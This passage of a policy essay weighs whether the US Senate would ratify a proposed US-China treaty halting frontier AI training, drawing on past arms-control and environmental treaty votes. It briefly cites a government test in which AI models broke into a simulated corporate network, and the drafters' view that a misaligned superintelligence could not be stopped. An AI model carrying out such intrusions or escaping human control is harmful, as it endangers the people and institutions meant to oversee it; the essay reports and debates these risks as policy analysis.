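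Most of the evidence is also American. In Australia, Canada and Russia, the government's own position largely decided the outcome. The lessons about senators and two-thirds votes may therefore apply only to the United States, though its refusal alone can stop a treaty.

### Refusal as quality control

The explanations so far treat refusal as a failure, whereas Lott thought the Senate had done its job in 1999 by stopping a bad treaty. There are serious arguments for his view. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, senators who approved every treaty from a dovish president would encourage that president to sign unsafe ones. Without a trusted endorser, senators must therefore refuse some of these treaties, even though they will sometimes refuse a good one.

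Refusal or delay has also led to better terms. Senators' doubts about the limits on underground nuclear tests helped bring about stronger inspections. In the 1970s the Foreign Relations Committee held back the Geneva Protocol until President Ford accepted restrictions on tear gas and herbicides.

The Senate's approval may make a commitment last longer, too. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that treaties were more durable than executive agreements, which bypass the two-thirds vote. Nyarko attributes this to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, which makes a treaty a stronger signal of commitment. Presidents may also choose treaties for agreements they already expect to last, which would explain part of the difference.

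Some critics of arms control think the Senate should be more skeptical still. *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), the record of a 2025 symposium, describes persistent beliefs about arms control as myths that "defy practical experience of the past century". The full study is Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026). The Geneva Protocol gives this view some support, because Italy ratified it and then used gas in Ethiopia. The test ban gives it less, because American laboratories have maintained their warheads without testing for longer than many critics thought possible.

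The quality-control argument works best when senators have studied a treaty and voted on it, but often they do neither. Presidents of both parties have listed the Law of the Sea Convention as a priority since 1994, and Kelley and Pevehouse note that it has sometimes had the support of more than two-thirds of the Senate. In 2009 Richard Lugar, the Republican who had opposed the test ban, complained that Senate leaders of both parties would not give floor time to contested treaties. If its leaders never scheduled a debate on a treaty, the Senate can hardly have judged that treaty unsafe.

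## What the record suggests for a frontier AI treaty

No treaty to limit frontier AI is before the US Senate, but in November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft as an example of what the United States and China could sign. MIRI is a private nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more capable general AI until it is safe to continue, which the researchers think could take decades.

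### The US-China draft

The main limit applies to training, the process that sets the billions of numbers inside a model. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and more of it generally produces a more capable model. The draft sets these thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, get approval, accept monitoring |
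| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any run over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Developers have already gone well past the top threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under such a treaty, companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

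To enforce the limits, governments would track the chips. Members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster too small to monitor could not easily break the ban. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and spying. New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using advanced lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

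The draft also bans some research. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they include it because better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 after about two years and 10^22 after a little over six, at which point anyone could train it without approval. The draft restricts work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training over many small sites. It does not restrict narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

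An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council acts by unanimous consensus, holds a review conference every three years and can amend the text. A country can withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which the others may make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. If a state or company tries to build it, members may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar limits but a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority vote.

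Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and proposes a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would then open channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

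### What governments and legislators have done so far

One AI treaty exists, but it does not limit how capable a system may be. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Parties promise that public authorities' use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention leaves out national defense and lets governments choose how to handle private companies. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council members, and did not get them in its first year.

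After President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term. However, ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

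In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

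The incident channel resembles an early step on MIRI's route, though neither government has promised to track its chips or limit training. These understandings are between presidents and do not need a Senate vote.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

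Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI without banning it. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has become law, and the one with a Republican backer, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. These bills show that legislators are interested in AI risks, but a senator who would vote to license frontier models might still refuse to stop companies from building them.

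### Whether the danger still looks distant

Some harm from AI is no longer distant. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely.

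But the draft treaty is aimed at a different danger. The British agency said the attackers were using cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, and the draft would leave existing models in use. A senator could reasonably say that the treaty would do little about current harm, and that the harm it would prevent has not arrived. The 1963 test ban had an advantage here, because it stopped fallout immediately as well as addressing a later danger.

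Superintelligence may still be nearer than the dangers that earlier treaties addressed. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts that AI will automate its own research, with median dates from 2028 to 2033. A senator elected in 2026 would still be in office for most of that period. The worst effects of warming were decades away when the Senate debated Kyoto.

Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The rest put the chance lower. Supporters of a treaty can argue that people would not board an airplane with a 5% chance of crashing. Opponents can answer that these estimates are guesses about a machine nobody has built, much as Hagel complained about climate models in 1997.

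A closer threat does not always help a treaty. Many senators in 1926 wanted to keep gas because they expected another gas war. If rival governments are using AI to break into American networks, some senators will conclude that the United States needs stronger models of its own.

### Who would pay

A few American companies would bear most of the immediate cost, along with their investors, the chip makers and the data center builders. In Putnam's account, such concentrated losses give a group special influence. People who hope for better medicines or faster economic growth would also lose something, but most of them would not know it.

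The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for more government oversight, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders bill. This does not amount to industry support for the draft, which would stop companies from building larger models for years, while oversight would let them continue under supervision. Even DuPont, which had accepted the Montreal Protocol's cuts, promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs only as substitutes became available, and AI companies have no substitute for their next models.

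Some companies might still do well. If nobody could train a better model, the firms that own the best existing ones would benefit from having no new competitors, just as CFC producers stood to benefit from higher prices under limits on CFCs. But investors have paid for growth, and a company whose product can never improve would be worth much less to them.

Ordinary voters have a different complaint. A poll that Cappelletti cites found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year before, partly because of local data centers. These voters might support a treaty that slowed construction, whatever they think of superintelligence. But a rule about electricity and water that did nothing about training could also satisfy them.

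### Whether the treaty would bind China

The draft is far stronger than Kyoto on this point, because China would accept the same limits on the same day, admit inspectors and share control of the council. Scher and colleagues think that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They estimate that even a treaty between the two countries would last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere reached the same point, so they want nearly every country to join.

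Xi's call for coordination suggests that Beijing would discuss limits, but it is no evidence that China would open its data centers. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left disagreements about AI chips and export controls unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on chips among the strains on the relationship. China would probably want the curbs lifted in return for joining a treaty. Senators who regard the curbs as the main American advantage would then have to give them up and accept the freeze as well.

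Supporters of the 1999 test ban could argue that a freeze favors whichever country is ahead. That argument is weaker for AI. American companies would keep their better existing models, but a trained model is a computer file that a spy can copy, and much of the American lead lies in the ability to make the next one.

### Whether anyone could check

Large training runs are probably easier to police than small nuclear tests, because they need thousands of expensive chips, which need buildings and a lot of electricity. A limit on training would resemble the 1963 test ban in this respect, since that ban covered explosions that other countries could easily detect.

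The research ban looks more like the zero-yield limit of 1999. One person can think of a new training method, and a laboratory can test it on a modest number of chips. Governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but an authoritarian state can frighten its scientists into silence more effectively than a democracy can.

A treaty limited to big training runs would therefore be easier to get through the Senate. Scher and colleagues argue that it would also fail, since a threefold gain in efficiency every year would soon let developers do what the treaty was meant to prevent while staying below its limit. A negotiator could reply that a few years of delay are worth having. Weighing the chance of passage against effectiveness is the hardest problem in the draft, and the earlier treaties give only partial guidance. The 1963 test ban passed because it allowed underground testing,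 and the arms race continued through those tests.

The rules for inspections would also attract criticism. In the draft, the council approves short-notice inspections by consensus. Read literally, that would allow either country to block an inspection of its own facilities. Lugar had objected to a much lower hurdle in the 1999 test ban. Majority voting, as in the book's version, would remove both China's veto over inspections and the American one. Every monitored run in the United States would also need the approval of both Chinese and American inspectors on the site. In 1997 senators worried that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets from chemical plants, and the code and data inside an AI laboratory are worth far more.

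### How long the limits would last

The draft has no end date. Its restrictions would stay until leaders judged the danger over. One possible test is whether alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has had years of success. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough.

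Senators have mostly objected to permanent commitments when they thought the country might need what it was giving up, and many would say it might need frontier AI. The right to withdraw on a year's notice should reassure some of them, but less so once they read that the other members could use that year to make sure the United States left without the means to develop frontier AI.

### Eleven Republicans

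Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November 2026. Their caucus will have 56 members in the new Congress, against 44 Republicans (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

If every senator votes, the treaty needs 67 votes, so the whole Democratic caucus and 11 Republicans would be enough. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If six Democrats from states with large AI industries or data centers opposed the treaty, it would need 17 Republicans. Thirty-four of the 44 Republicans could block it on their own.

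Eleven is a quarter of the Republican senators. The share who voted for earlier treaties gives some idea of how hard that would be:

| Past vote | Republicans in favor | Same share of 44 | Total with all 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 4 of 55 | 3 | 59 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | At least 19 of 50 | 17 | 73 |

Two of the three would pass, but those two cost the United States little and had industry support, which would not be true of the MIRI draft. A more recent sign is the May 2024 letter in which all 49 Republican senators opposed the pandemic agreement.

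The president matters too, because only he can send a treaty to the Senate. Trump's term ends in January 2029, shortly after the Senate elected in 2028 takes its seats, so the 56–44 split applies only to a treaty that he (or a successor during this term) submits. Trump opposes global rules for AI. If he changed his mind and signed a treaty, he would win over many Republicans whom no Democratic president could, because senators tend to trust arms agreements from presidents they regard as hawkish. Sanders made a similar point when he recalled that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Democrats might then be harder to satisfy than Republicans, and 34 of their 56 senators could also block the treaty.

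Congress could approve the same agreement through an ordinary act, which needs fewer senators than a treaty does. Ending a filibuster would take 60 votes, which means winning over four Republicans. The act would also need a majority in the House, which Democrats will control. The president would still have to sign it, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Opponents would also say that a commitment this large belongs in a treaty, as Republican senators said of the pandemic agreement.

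### Six suggestions, and the trouble with each

**Senators should take part in the negotiation.** Hughes included senators in his delegation in 1921, and the Senate approved his gas treaty unanimously. For an AI treaty, the most useful members would be Republicans who distrust China and whom other Republicans trust on defense. They would also help Beijing understand what the Senate will not accept. The risk is that a senator or adviser who has taken part in the talks makes a more damaging opponent, as Carter found when Edward Rowny left the SALT II delegation. Including senators may also lead to leaks and lengthen the talks.

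**The treaty should have a fixed term.** Legislators would need much less certainty to approve a five-year treaty with an option to renew than a permanent ban. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed one extension of up to five years, and in 2021 the two presidents extended it without another Senate vote. But it expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. A known end date in an AI treaty would also let each side prepare to resume, by stockpiling chips and planning a training run to start as soon as the treaty expired. Supporters of a long halt would object that five years might not be enough time to make AI safe.

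**A treaty should come with safeguards.** In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban in return for promises to continue underground tests and maintain the weapons laboratories. The equivalent for AI might be money for cyber defense, secure data centers, safety research and a guarantee that American firms could go on improving medical and industrial systems. Clinton's conditions for the chemical weapons treaty could also be adapted, for example by keeping copies of American code in the United States. But hawks would most want a team ready to resume frontier training quickly. If both countries kept one, each could break out of the treaty within months, and each would know that the other could.

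**The record suggests passing a domestic law first.** The United States had already limited itself by law or policy before it approved the chemical weapons treaty and the Kigali Amendment, so the treaties mostly restricted other countries. A federal licensing system for frontier models would create the records and inspectors that a treaty needs, and it would give companies a reason to want the same rules abroad. But until a treaty took effect, the law would hold back only American developers, which is the main argument against strict regulation now. Congress could write a law that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent. That would address the complaint about fairness, but it would let Beijing decide when American regulation starts. Any such law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

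**Organized support from industry would help.** Chemical companies helped pass three of the successful treaties. AI companies might back limits that also bound Chinese rivals and the makers of free models, and cloud companies could keep selling access to existing systems. However, firms that help write a treaty tend to write it to their own advantage. They would most likely set the threshold just above their own next model and make the rules too expensive for newcomers, and the public might then reject the treaty for good reasons.

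**Supporters should count votes before asking for one.** In 1999 the test ban's supporters pressed for a vote without knowing that Kyl could already block the treaty. Separate private counts by supporters and opponents would have prevented that vote. The counts should stay private because publishing them would show the last few undecided senators how much bargaining power they had. However, a treaty without a deadline may wait indefinitely, as the Law of the Sea Convention has since 1994.

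These suggestions conflict. Involving senators, involving industry and passing a domestic law would each take years, while trends in AI training are a reason to move quickly. The record is also too small to show that any of these steps caused a legislature to approve a treaty.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Warheads and refrigerants changed slowly enough that treaties on them could wait years for Senate approval. The chemical weapons ban took more than four years to get from signature to approval, and the Kigali Amendment took almost six. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with about an eightieth of the operations. A computing threshold set at signing would then allow far more capable systems than the negotiators intended. The Senate approved the limited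 test ban two months after the talks ended, and over a delay that short, computing needs would fall only by a factor of about 1.2.

The draft handles this by letting a technical body lower the thresholds without a new treaty. The body's director could make emergency changes for 30 days before needing the council's approval. The Montreal Protocol had a similar provision, which worked well, but a dispute over later additions stalled the Stockholm Convention in Congress. Tightening an AI threshold could shut down a company's most important project overnight, so senators would closely examine who controls the change.

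AI also offers much more than the things earlier treaties restricted. Few people outside the laboratories missed atmospheric nuclear tests, and most people barely noticed when their refrigerators stopped using CFCs. Frontier models already help people at work, and a better one might speed up the search for a cancer drug. Restricting them would therefore impose a large loss on legislators' own voters, and soon. The treaty would have Kyoto's cost problem, and its supporters could not promise that daily life would stay roughly the same.

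The last difference favors the treaty. Legislatures could usually reconsider a treaty they had refused. The Senate shelved the Geneva Protocol and approved it 48 years later. The United States has also refrained from nuclear testing without ratifying the test ban. But if Scher and colleagues are right that a misaligned superintelligence would be impossible to stop, the Senate would not survive to correct a mistaken refusal. They also argue that waiting for clear warning signs is dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when in training a model will become dangerous.

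However, some mistakes in the other direction would also be hard to undo. A body that tracks nearly every powerful chip and every leading researcher would hold unusual power. Scher and colleagues answer that a private company in sole control of a superintelligence would hold far more, with perhaps one to ten people in charge. Their reply is fair if superintelligence is close, but weak if it is fifty years away and the surveillance starts now.

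### Why a refusal could be right

A senator could take the danger seriously and still vote no, because the vote depends on how much the treaty would reduce the danger. That reduction can be small even when the danger is large.

Suppose that a life is worth $10 million, a round figure close to those federal agencies use. Losing all 340 million Americans would then be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If the treaty cost the country $10 trillion in lost growth and inventions, an invented number, it would break even by lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points. Scher and colleagues would say that a halt lowers a 10% risk by much more than that. But a senator who expected China to cheat, or other countries to finish the work a few years later, might think that the treaty would take the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, which would not be worth $10 trillion on this reckoning. (Counting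 foreigners or future generations would make the treaty look better, and counting the lives that new medicines could save would make it look worse.)

The treaty might even increase the danger. If careful developers stopped while a secret state project continued, the first superintelligence would come from the people least willing to follow rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a covert project and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. The clause on military force is meant to make war less likely by setting out other steps first, but a government that wrongly suspected a hidden data center could cite it to justify an attack.

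Legislatures also have ordinary reasons to send a treaty text back. The companion draft calls its numerical limits best guesses, and its drafters say they are not versed in international law. Senators have sometimes improved treaties by holding them up, but that takes time. They held up the two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions for more than a decade, during which the explosions remained as easy to measure as before. After the same delay, at the present rate of progress, developers could train a given AI model with less than one fifty-thousandth of the computing needed at the start.
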